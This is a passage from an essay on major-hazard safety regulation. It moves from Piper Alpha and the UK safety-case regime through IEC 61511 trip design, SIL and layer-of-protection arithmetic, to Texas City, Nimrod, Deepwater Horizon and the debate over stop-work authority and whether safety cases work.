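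Tartan began to shut down its oil production only at about 22.40, and Claymore at about 23.00. According to CCPS, the managers knew Piper was in trouble but not how badly, and assumed that somebody would tell them to stop if necessary. Piper could not tell them because the explosion had cut its communications. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* gives a blunter account, in which the crews could see the fire but did not feel empowered to shut down without instructions from shore. A lack of information and a lack of permission probably both contributed to the delay.

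The law already put a manager in charge of each platform, with the power to shut it down. In practice, these managers had little local authority because they expected head office in Aberdeen, more than a hundred miles from the fire, to decide when to use that power. A shutdown was also expensive, and managers had no training for an emergency on someone else's platform.

How much harm the delay did is less clear. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but that releasing the pressure in the gas lines would have taken far too long. They also think Piper was doomed once the first gas line burst, only twenty minutes after the explosion. If the two managers grasped the scale of the fire only shortly before then, even a prompt decision might have come too late to save the platform, though it might still have given the men in the living quarters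 more time.

### Cullen's remedy

Government inspectors had visited Piper in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's view that their findings were in striking contrast to the evidence at the inquiry. Wakeham explained that the inspections had concentrated too much on hardware and too little on how the company managed safety. Checking a relief valve, for example, would not show an inspector whether each shift told the next what it needed to know.

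The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The main one was that every operator should prepare a safety case covering its safety management system, its controls on major hazards, and a temporary refuge with ways to evacuate, escape and be rescued. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Goals would replace most of the detailed rules, though Cullen expected some to remain. Operators would audit themselves and the regulator would check the audits. Offshore regulation would move from the Department of Energy to HSE.

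On the day the report came out, Marjorie Mowlam, an MP whose constituents worked offshore, said that auditors had already told Occidental to stop leaving the fire pumps on manual, and asked how anyone would know that the new audits would work. Wakeham replied that operators would have to include audit arrangements in their safety cases and that the regulator would make sure the audits happened. This only partly answered her question, because the 1983 audit had happened too and Occidental had failed to act on it.

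Another MP, Ron Leighton, pointed out that safety representatives in Norway could stop a job they thought dangerous. Wakeham preferred the British arrangement, in which safety committees gave workers a voice and a right to call in inspectors, but the power to stop work stayed mainly with managers.

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put the central recommendation into law. Operators of existing installations had to submit their safety cases by November 1993, and no installation could operate after November 1995 without an accepted case. HSE could therefore halt production by rejecting a poor case, a power that the safety reports of 1984 had not given it.

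### A master for every platform

The post of offshore installation manager came out of an earlier disaster, the collapse of the drilling rig Sea Gem in the North Sea in 1965, which killed 13 men. The inquiry called for every rig to have a "master" with "unquestioned authority", like the captain of a ship, and an Act of 1971 required a registered manager on each installation. Piper, Claymore and Tartan all had one in 1988, so the night of the fire is evidence that a legal title does little by itself to make someone take command.

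Offshore managers' authority had been modelled on a ship captain's since Sea Gem, but companies had not tested managers' ability to command as shipping lines test captains. Cullen recommended that operators choose managers partly for this ability and give them regular practice in emergency decisions, including when to evacuate. HSE later paid for research by the psychologist Rhona Flin on how companies select and train offshore managers to handle a crisis.

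Regulations made in 1995 require the duty holder to keep a competent manager in charge of every installation at all times, and to give that manager the resources to do the job. The manager can have someone restrained or put ashore if safety requires it. If a platform normally has nobody aboard, its manager can be based elsewhere.

### The law today

Onshore, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) have replaced the 1984 rules. They divide hazardous sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, and only upper-tier sites need a safety report. HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* shows how inspectors can compare a report with set criteria and with past accidents in which technical safeguards were missing or badly applied. HSE warns that this guidance dates from the start of the COMAH regime and may not reflect current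 thinking.

Separate regulations from 2015 govern offshore safety cases in most British waters. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025) sets out the procedure. An operator uploads the case, and inspectors raise an "assessment issue" wherever missing or inaccurate information may hide a gap in the protection. The operator may have to resolve these issues before the regulator will accept the case. After acceptance, the operator uploads a controlled copy that includes any amendments it has promised.

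| | COMAH safety report | Offshore safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The operator of an upper-tier site onshore | The operator or owner of the installation |
| What it contains | The site and its substances, possible major accidents, the measures against them, the safety management system and emergency plans | The installation, its major hazards and their controls, the safety management system, and arrangements for refuge, evacuation and rescue |
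| Who assesses it | HSE with the environmental regulator, or ONR in place of HSE on nuclear sites | The Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator |
| Does the regulator accept it? | No, but a new site must wait for the regulator's conclusions, and the regulator must prohibit operation if safety measures are seriously deficient | Yes, before the installation operates |
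| When it changes | Review at least every five years, and before changes that could significantly affect major hazards | Thorough review at least every five years, and fresh acceptance before a material change |

The Offshore Major Accident Regulator responds less formally to a five-yearly review of a safety case than to a new case. It sends no letter after the review, and an operator that hears nothing need take no further action. It does issue a formal decision on a material change, which would probably include moving control of a platform to shore or handing it to a learning controller.

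### How much is enough?

Both kinds of document must address when a company may stop adding safeguards. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* describes the test as weighing a risk against the "trouble, time and money" needed to control it. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if this burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

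Most decisions under ALARP need no arithmetic, because HSE expects companies to adopt recognised good practice first. Making one permit refer to another costs almost nothing. Calculation is more useful for expensive extras. Suppose that a proposed safeguard would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and would last 25 years. The number of deaths it can be expected to prevent is:

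10 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) × 25 = 0.0225

If 44 sites each installed it, they would prevent about one death between them.

The next step is to put a price on that reduction. British officials use the value of preventing a fatality, which comes largely from what people would pay for small improvements in their own safety. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The government's figure for road safety, which other departments also use, has been roughly £2 million in the 2020s and changes from year to year. At a round £2 million, the safeguard is worth:

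0.0225 × £2,000,000 = £45,000

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a safeguard that costs more than its £45,000 benefit. ALARP multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost. HSE has no fixed formula for this factor. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors suggested about three for risks to workers, and up to ten where members of the public faced high risks. A factor of three raises the limit to £135,000, and a factor of ten raises it to £450,000. The company should buy the safeguard if it costs £100,000, and has a good argument for refusing if it costs £600,000. At £200,000, the answer depends on the factor, which is a matter of judgement.

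Analysts usually also discount benefits in later years. At 1.5% a year, the Treasury's rate for effects on health and life, the £45,000 falls to about £37,000. A full calculation would also account for injuries, environmental damage and any money the safeguard saves.

These adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty in the accident rate. If the true chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000 a year and the safeguard still cuts it by nine-tenths, the benefit is ten times larger, or £450,000 before any disproportion factor. Nobody can measure such a rate by watching one plant for a few years, so the estimate depends on failure data from elsewhere and on the analyst's assumptions. The company that would pay for the safeguard usually also produces the estimate. About a year before Piper Alpha burned, an engineering report warned Occidental that a large gas fire could make it hard to evacuate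 the platform safely. The company's managers thought such a fire unlikely and pointed to their existing protective systems. If they had done this calculation, they would presumably have used their own low estimate, and almost any further protection would have looked too expensive.

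## Automatic protection that does not depend on the operator, 1990s to 2000s

Machines could stop industrial plants long before anyone proposed letting AI do so. At Three Mile Island the reactor shut itself down eight seconds into the accident, before the operators had decided anything. Older automatic shutdown devices, known as trips, were mostly simple, such as electrical relays wired to do one job, and an engineer could work out most of the ways they might fail. From the 1980s companies increasingly used computers instead.

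Brazendale (1995) explained why this worried safety engineers. Complexity makes design errors hard to find, and a program can fail in so many ways that nobody can test them all. Given a set of readings its designer never tried, a computer might do nothing or open a valve at the wrong time. HSE had published guidance on such systems in 1987. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, spent much of the 1990s on a general standard. An ILO Encyclopaedia entry on the draft, then numbered IEC 1508, already treats electronic systems as one of several kinds of protection, along with mechanical ones such as relief valves.

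The finished standard, IEC 61508, appeared in parts between 1998 and 2000 and covers electronic safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511 followed in 2003 for process plants, with a second edition in 2016. Neither standard is law, but Ladkin (2008) notes that HSE uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has met the ALARP test. In its *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, HSE recognises IEC 61511 as good practice and expects a site that uses an unrecognised standard to justify that choice in its safety report.

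### A separate machine with one job

A safety instrumented system has a sensor, a logic solver that determines whether to act, and a final element, usually a valve, that carries out the action. The guidance volume of IEC 61511, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), gives a typical example in which the system closes a particular valve within five seconds when the pressure in a particular vessel reaches 100 bar. Engineers have to write down the trip point, the action and the safe state before they build anything, so the system can stop the plant but cannot judge more generally what is dangerous.

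HSE's *Functional safety* says that companies normally design the basic process control system, by contrast, for flexible, complex operation and to maximise production. The main volume of the standard, also available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), requires enough separation to prevent an ordinary control system from compromising the safety functions. The two systems may exchange information, and they may even share a sensor if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Sharing a sensor is a serious concession because, if a shared pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller lets the pressure rise and the trip detects nothing wrong.

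Normally, either the automatic system or the operator can stop the plant, but only a person can restart it. Unless the design specification states otherwise, there must be a manual control, such as an emergency button, that works without the logic solver. After a trip, the plant must stay in its safe state until it is reset.

### Four grades of reliability

The standards assign each automatic safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant needs only occasionally, the level depends on how often it may fail when the process passes the limit, an event engineers call a demand.

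| SIL | Share of demands on which the function may fail | Reduction in the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The grade applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve, so buying a "SIL 2" logic solver does not by itself make the trip SIL 2. The grade also affects how engineers design and check the system, because they cannot count software errors the way they count worn valves. The 2003 edition let companies use a general-purpose programmable logic solver at SIL 2 based on its past record, but only after a formal assessment. One condition was that it used neither artificial intelligence nor "dynamic reconfiguration". SIL 4 is rare in process plants, and the standard advises changing the process or adding other safeguards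 instead.

A trip may sit idle for years with a fault that nobody has noticed. Staff therefore carry out proof tests, which check that the whole function still works. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden dangerous fault keeps growing until somebody finds and repairs it. Suppose such faults arise in a trip once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year, and staff test it every three years. On average a fault will have been there for half the interval, so the trip's average chance of failing on demand is about:

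0.02 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.03, or 3%

That is good enough for SIL 1, provided the test finds every fault. HSE points out that it may not, because some parts cannot be tested while the plant is running, and testing an explosion-suppression canister would destroy it.

A test can also leave a protection disabled. In December 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank's level gauge had stuck, and the control-room alarms relied on the same gauge. A separate switch should have stopped the filling, but after an earlier test nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position, because the people who installed and used the switch did not understand what the padlock was for. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* lists Buncefield among the major accidents in which poor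 control of process conditions or electrical risks was a main or underlying cause.

### Counting the layers

Many companies use layer of protection analysis to decide which SIL a trip needs. The analyst estimates how often something starts a dangerous sequence, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each of the other safeguards fails to interrupt it. The SIL depends on how much the trip must reduce the resulting frequency to meet the company's target.

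Take an invented pressure vessel. Its control loop, the sensor, controller and valve that hold the pressure steady, fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. An alarm with its own sensor then alerts the operator, who fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10. A relief valve fails 1 time in 100. Without a trip, the vessel would burst this often:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years

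The company's target is no more than 3 in a million a year. The standard does not set this figure, which depends on national law and on what the company considers tolerable. The trip's permitted chance of failure is:

0.000003 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.03, or 3%

This falls in the band for SIL 1, and the trip with a proof test every three years just meets it.

The operator's figure is the least certain of these. HSE allows 1 in 100 at best, where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a company claims that an alarm and its operator reduce risk more than tenfold, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* treats the two together as a safety instrumented system, with the design and testing that this involves. The other figures are assumptions too, and the Bureau of Indian Standards advises companies to compare them with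 experience. If the loop failed every year instead of every ten years, the trip's allowed probability of failure would fall to a tenth of its previous value.

### One system with two jobs

If the company removes the operator and has the control system respond to the alarm as well, the alarm layer no longer counts as protection against this accident. The accident begins with a failure of the control system, so the system that is supposed to respond has already failed when the alarm sounds. This is true even though the control system might respond faster than a person and, on most days, more reliably.

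| | Operator answers the alarm | Control system answers the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop fails | 0.1 times a year | 0.1 times a year |
| Response to the alarm fails | 1 in 10 | Not counted |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Vessel bursts without a trip | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Target | 3 in a million a year | 3 in a million a year |
| Trip may fail on | 3% of demands | 0.3% of demands |
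| Grade needed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

The trip now has to be ten times as reliable, whether the control system is a simple program or a learning controller. With the same equipment, staff would have to test it about every sixteen weeks instead of every three years. More frequent testing would often not have been enough under the 2003 edition, which normally required duplicate sensors and valves at SIL 2 so that one fault could not disable the trip.

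A company could recover the lost credit by giving the alarm response to a second, separate control system. The 2016 edition permits this within limits, which Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) sets out. The company may count one protection layer within such systems if a failure of the ordinary control system starts the sequence, and two if something else does. Each layer must be independent of the initiating failure and of the other layer. A backup controller that runs in parallel, ready to take over, does not qualify.

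The backup fails this test because of common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several devices at once. Two controllers with the same software may produce the same error at the same moment. Mechanical safeguards can also fail together. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of process material that plugs both the relief valves and the trip's sensors. Multiplying 1 in 10 by 1 in 100 is valid only if no such shared cause exists.

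People can also fail the test, as at Buncefield, where an operator watching the stuck gauge had no more information than the control system did. At the Malaysian refinery, the company already gives no credit for the alarm on column C-1, so automating the response there would not change the calculation. By this method, replacing a person reduces protection only where that person had separate information and enough time to use it.

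### How far to trust ordinary control

The worked example assumes that the control loop fails once in ten years. A confident company might prefer to assume once in a hundred years. That would cut the estimated accident rate, before counting the trip's protection, to 1 in 100,000 a year. The trip could then fail on 30% of demands, which is too unreliable to earn any SIL.

Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 rules this out. Unless a company builds its control system to the standard, it may not assume a dangerous failure rate better than 1 in 100,000 per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is:

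0.00001 × 8,760 = 0.0876 failures a year, or one about every 11 years

The example's 0.1 is therefore close to the best figure available. The consultancy Kenexis calls the clause probably "the most argued-over sentence" in the standard. The objections are understandable, since many loops run for longer than 11 years without trouble. But showing with 95% confidence that a single loop fails less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. Combining records from many loops would take less time, although the company would have to show that the loops were alike and that nobody had changed them.

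A company can claim a lower failure rate by designing and managing the control system as a safety system. For functions that work continuously, the SIL 1 band begins just below 1 failure in 100,000 hours. Under a separate rule, an ordinary control system acting as a safeguard can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Even for protections this weak, HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for control and safety to be independent wherever that is reasonably practicable.

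### Who may bypass a trip

IEC 61511 leaves the choice of who may bypass a trip to each company's safety planning and to national law, and regulates the conditions for a bypass. Designers should minimise the need for bypasses while the plant is running, and must protect the bypass switches with keys or passwords. An alarm or a procedure must alert the operator that part of the system is out of action. Alarms and manual shutdown should keep working during a bypass. These rules would make a casual bypass difficult, but the person who wants the bypass may also hold the key, so the rules do not guarantee a second opinion.

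Under the 2016 edition, a company must now define how long a bypass may last and provide other measures to keep the plant safe in the meantime, as Derbyshire (2016) explained in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*. A guide from Schneider Electric, which sells safety systems, quotes a further condition that the plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis has found those measures adequate.

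With its trip bypassed and nothing in its place, the vessel would burst at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, so eleven days of bypass would use up the whole year's target of 3 in a million. If the control system also answered the alarm, the bypass would use it up in 26 hours. Derbyshire noted that companies often assume repairs will take eight hours, which can be too optimistic. The new edition requires companies to identify spare parts and keep them ready.

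Even with a key, no one may change a trip permanently until the company has analysed the effects and authorised the change. Since 2016, a change to the program has also required full revalidation. Sensors that accept remote commands must be locked against accidental changes from elsewhere, unless a safety review has approved remote access.

### Shutdowns that cause harm

Trips can also create danger. Several units that shut down together may send more gas to the flare than it can burn, and the standard requires designers to look for such combinations of states that are safe individually but dangerous together. Restarting means heating and refilling equipment, often with some trips temporarily overridden because pressure or flow is not yet normal. HSE therefore expects a safety report to show that the company has considered whether its safety systems could cause accidents.

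Many false trips result from a deliberate design choice. Designers often use a valve that is held open by power and closed by a spring, so that a power failure leaves the plant safe. A broken wire can therefore shut down a healthy plant. HSE classes this as a "safe" failure, although that term fits the valve better than it fits the restart that staff then have to carry out. Staff who have experienced several false trips may also be quicker to bypass the protection.

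The usual remedy is to have several sensors vote. Suppose that each sensor misses a dangerous pressure 1 time in 100 and wrongly reports one every ten years, and that staff repair a false reading within about four days. If the sensors fail independently, the results are roughly:

| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | Every 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 1 in 10,000 | Every 5 years |
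| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 50 | Every 5,000 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 3 in 10,000 | Every 1,700 years |

Two-out-of-three voting gives most of the benefit of both two-sensor arrangements, but the last row is too optimistic because it leaves out faults that affect all three sensors together. If one fault in ten is of this kind, the sensors miss about 1 danger in 800 and cause a false trip about once a century. Engineers call that fraction the beta factor, and a draft of IEC 61508 by IEC (1997) includes tables for estimating it. Extra sensors also don't make the valve more reliable, and HSE says that such final elements are frequently the least reliable part of a trip.

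Designers can also make the shutdown smaller, as on C-1, where the trip cuts off only the steam. The standard requires them to set a maximum rate of false trips and requires the plant's staff to investigate any that occur. These measures don't help much where stopping is itself dangerous, as it can be at a waterworks. Some chemical reactions also need cooling or an injected inhibitor to stay under control, so their protection has to start equipment and keep it supplied with power and water.

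## Texas City, Nimrod and Deepwater Horizon: doubts about safety cases and the right to stop work, 2005 to 2015

Restarting a plant can be more dangerous than running it. On 23 March 2005, staff at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped liquid into a distillation tower while its outlet valve stayed closed. A faulty gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid when the tower held more than 150, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The tower overfilled, and liquid shot out of a vent stack open to the air. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

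The day supervisor had left that morning because of a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit took over. One board operator was running that unit and two others. The operator could have stopped the start-up at any time but saw no reason to do so from the gauge reading.

The people who died were not involved in the restart. They were in or near contractors' office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the unit, and nobody had warned them that the unit was starting up.

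### A rule without a target

Texas City operated under the process safety management rule, which requires employers to document safe operating limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued the rule in 1992. Congress had ordered it in 1990, the year after an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant near Houston killed 23 people. The rule covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable material.

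The rule has 14 elements, including training, maintenance and accident investigation. The central one is the process hazard analysis, in which the employer must "identify, evaluate, and control" the hazards of a process. The employer must update this analysis every five years. Another element requires written procedures for managing changes to the plant.

BP did review the siting of one trailer under its procedure for managing change. The reviewers attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured its distance from a warehouse, but they did not analyse what an explosion would do to the people inside. BP then put eight more trailers nearby without any review. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), a staff report on a later accident, points out that OSHA did not cite BP for the poor review, because completing one was enough to comply.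 (The Chemical Safety Board, or CSB, is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules or impose fines.)

| | OSHA's 1992 rule | British offshore safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the hazard analysis? | Usually nobody outside the company, unless there is an accident, a complaint or an inspection | The regulator, who may reject it |
| How far must the company reduce risk? | The rule sets no target | ALARP |
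| May the plant run without approval? | Yes | No |
| What role do workers have? | The employer must consult them | They also elect safety representatives, whose position the law protects |

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has studied several of these accidents, thought American companies already did much of the analysis that a safety case needs. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, wrote that the main things missing were an argument that a regulator must accept, a regulator expert enough to judge it, and a general duty to reduce risk.

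American law does contain a general duty, but it applies only to recognised hazards that are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". Hopkins explained why this rarely helps at a plant with several safeguards. The pressure vessel in the earlier example would burst a hundred times as often without its relief valve, but with the trip still working, that would be only about once in 3,000 years. It would be hard to persuade a court that such an accident was likely.

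OSHA relies on specific rules, and companies can argue about whether those rules apply. In 2009 it proposed $87 million in new fines for Texas City, partly because old relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice" and that most American refineries did not meet it either. Under ALARP, the question would have been whether BP could reasonably have replaced the valves.

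### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod showed that a safety case could be as empty as BP's trailer review. The Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of a type that had flown for more than thirty years, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct soon after the aircraft refuelled in flight.

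BAE Systems, which maintained the Nimrod's design, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. In the safety case, the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was rated improbable.

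Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had started from the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", which turned the safety case into paperwork. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that the people writing them would begin by looking for danger. Later, as a judge, Haddon-Cave (2017) still complained in *Zen and Safety Cases* about their length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and lack of input from the people who operate the equipment.

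### Two commanders on one rig

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Earlier that evening the crew had lowered the pressure in the well to test whether its cement seal would hold. Pressure built up again in the drill pipe, a sign that the seal was leaking. The rig's crew and BP's representatives on board persuaded themselves that the pressure had a harmless cause and carried on. Data from the well also went to BP's offices in Houston, but nobody there had the job of watching it for signs of a blowout.

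The rig belonged to another company, Transocean, and had two commanders. An offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. The US Coast Guard found that, after the explosion, this arrangement caused confusion about who could order the rig to disconnect from the well, and may have delayed the attempt. When a crew member pressed the disconnect button, the disconnection failed. The explosion may already have damaged the cables, so an earlier attempt might have worked.

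Every worker on the Deepwater Horizon had company permission to stop a dangerous job. Federal investigators found that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings contributed to the blowout.

### Anyone may stop, one person may restart

The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), addressed both problems in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). This rule made stop-work authority, until then a matter of company policy, a legal requirement. Everyone on an offshore facility may stop work or refuse a task, "without fear of reprisal", if they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops safely.

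The rule also created "ultimate work authority", which belongs to one named person. If several facilities are connected or working close together, one person must have this authority over all of them. Everyone must know who that person is, including when the role passes to someone else. In an emergency, the holder may take whatever action they judge most effective.

The power to restart work is much narrower than the power to stop it. Work may resume only when "the individual on the facility" with ultimate work authority decides that the danger has passed, and someone must record the decision in writing. A restart ordered from an office on shore would be hard to reconcile with those words. BSEE changed its rules on safety audits in June 2026, but the eCFR shows that the rules on both kinds of authority have not changed since 2013.

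Companies seldom publish figures on how often workers stop jobs, but there is more evidence on what discourages workers from doing so. A few weeks before the blowout, consultants surveyed the Deepwater Horizon's crew for Transocean and judged the rig relatively strong on safety, but 46% of those surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

### A leaking pipe at Richmond

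The right to stop work is probably most useful when the danger is obvious and the job is small. At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012, the danger was a small leak from a pipe, and stopping work would have meant shutting down a crude oil unit. Managers, operators and firefighters kept the unit running while they stripped off insulation to find the hole, hoping to clamp it. About two and a half hours after the leak was discovered, the pipe burst. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire, but all escaped without serious injury. Around 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment.

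Chevron's employees had stop-work authority too, but no one used it to shut the unit down. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015) announced a final report that criticised the refinery's safety culture and its response to the leak. Company surveys had found employees less willing to use the authority in 2010 than in 2008. Investigators thought that such programmes can fail because workers expect someone more senior to decide, don't want to hold up the job, or fear punishment. With managers standing beside the leak, Chevron's workers must have been strongly tempted to leave the decision to them.

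The decisions that mattered most came years earlier. Sulphur in crude oil gradually thins steel pipes, and Chevron's technical staff had proposed measures against it. In 2006 a review of a planned change limited the replacement to a small section of the line, so the part that later burst stayed in service. No worker could have called this an imminent danger at the time.

### The proposal for California

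In a December 2013 report, the CSB's staff proposed that California replace its refinery rules with a safety-case regime. BIC Magazine's *CSB throws out safety case regime for CA refineries* reported that the American Petroleum Institute and the Western States Petroleum Association lobbied against the change. At a meeting in Richmond in January 2014, the board voted two to one to postpone its decision for 120 days. The chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, wanted to adopt the report at once. KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014) quotes Beth Rosenberg, who voted for the delay, as "90 percent sure" that she wanted a new regime.

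The board asked for an expert panel to examine whether safety cases work. Its staff replied that the panel set up after Texas City had cost about $30 million, all of which BP paid, and that the CSB could not afford another. Investigators and a board member visited Britain instead.

In November 2014 the board unanimously approved a milder version, under which refineries would not have needed approval to operate. The board asked California to strengthen its existing rule by adding a target of ALARP "or similar", having competent officials review each hazard analysis, and giving workers the power to stop unsafe work until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator stepped in.

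California's new refinery rule took effect in October 2017. Companies must study how their pipes and vessels deteriorate, check whether their safeguards work, and consider removing a hazard before adding protection against it. They must also have stop-work procedures, as UCLA LOSH's *Employee Involvement* (2026) notes. These procedures divide authority as SB 966, the bill described earlier, does, so the decision to shut down a unit stays with its qualified operator.

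California's refinery rule does not require companies to send their hazard analyses to the regulator, or the regulator to review them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted this in 2021, partly because officials can ask to see an analysis, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. California's refineries must do much of the analysis that a safety case requires, but they don't have to convince the regulator before they operate.

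Federal law has changed less. In August 2026, OSHA's rule in the eCFR still required employers to consult workers but gave workers no power to stop a process. The CSB has urged OSHA to add this power, in a letter reprinted in USW (2022), a United Steelworkers union guide to negotiating the right with employers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates many of the same plants, proposed stop-work provisions for the most hazardous processes, as Primatech's *Amendments to EPA's RMP Rule* explains. The EPA adopted them in 2024 and gave companies until 2027 to comply, but said in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 rule.

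### Do safety cases work?

The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill. The commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea's safety cases, but Leveson studied the idea and opposed it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection, which she restated in an online discussion, *NYTimes* (2014), is confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and find it. The Nimrod case is a good example.

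Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to set up the British and Australian offshore regimes, replied in *"The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation": A review*. He agreed that the bias is real and said that this is why an outside regulator must challenge every case. The Nimrod's safety case had no outside regulator, and the people who commissioned it also approved it, so its failure is weak evidence about how a regime with a sceptical inspector would perform. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Staff White Paper* (2014) reports that an onshore inspector told the board's visitors he initially rejected almost every safety report he received. His account supports Wilkinson's view that outside challenge is valuable, but also Leveson's view that companies left to themselves write poor safety cases.

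Leveson preferred the approach of the US Navy, which sets detailed requirements for its submarines and demands evidence that each boat meets them. Wilkinson objected that the navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas almost every oil platform is different. His objection is reasonable, although much of the equipment on those platforms is standard. A more general defence of safety cases is that prescriptive rules don't remove confirmation bias, since a company can be just as eager to believe that it has complied. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises but regard confirmation bias as a credible concern.

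The accident figures cannot settle the argument. Leveson wrote that offshore oil had "much higher accident rates" under safety cases, but Wilkinson pointed out that she gave no source. The figures that defenders cite are not much better:

- Fatalities per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones from 2004 to 2009, even though many of the same companies worked in both. But most such deaths come from falls, vehicles and other everyday accidents, and Wilkinson himself warned that these are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.
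- A study for HSE in 1999 found that British offshore accident rates fell until 1994 and then rose slightly. The 1992 regulations did not require accepted cases until late 1995, so most of the fall came before the regime was fully in force.
- Leaks of oil and gas in the British North Sea fell between 2000 and 2013. They are closer to what a safety case should prevent, but companies reported them voluntarily, and there are no figures for what would have happened under different rules.

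HSE inspections between 2004 and 2007 found widespread problems with maintaining safety-critical equipment on platforms that all had accepted safety cases. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the regulator found the problems and acted on them.

Major accidents are also too rare for accident counts to show whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has averaged one major accident every ten years and then adopts safety cases. Even if they make no difference, the chance of no accident in the next ten years is about 37%. It would take roughly 30 years without an accident to bring that chance down to 5%, and by then the equipment, the companies and the regulator would all have changed. The best evidence therefore supports a more modest claim. A 2003 review for HSE found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification of hazards, in some companies because nobody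 had examined the operation so systematically before. I expect that benefit to depend heavily on who examines the operation.

### Who should decide?

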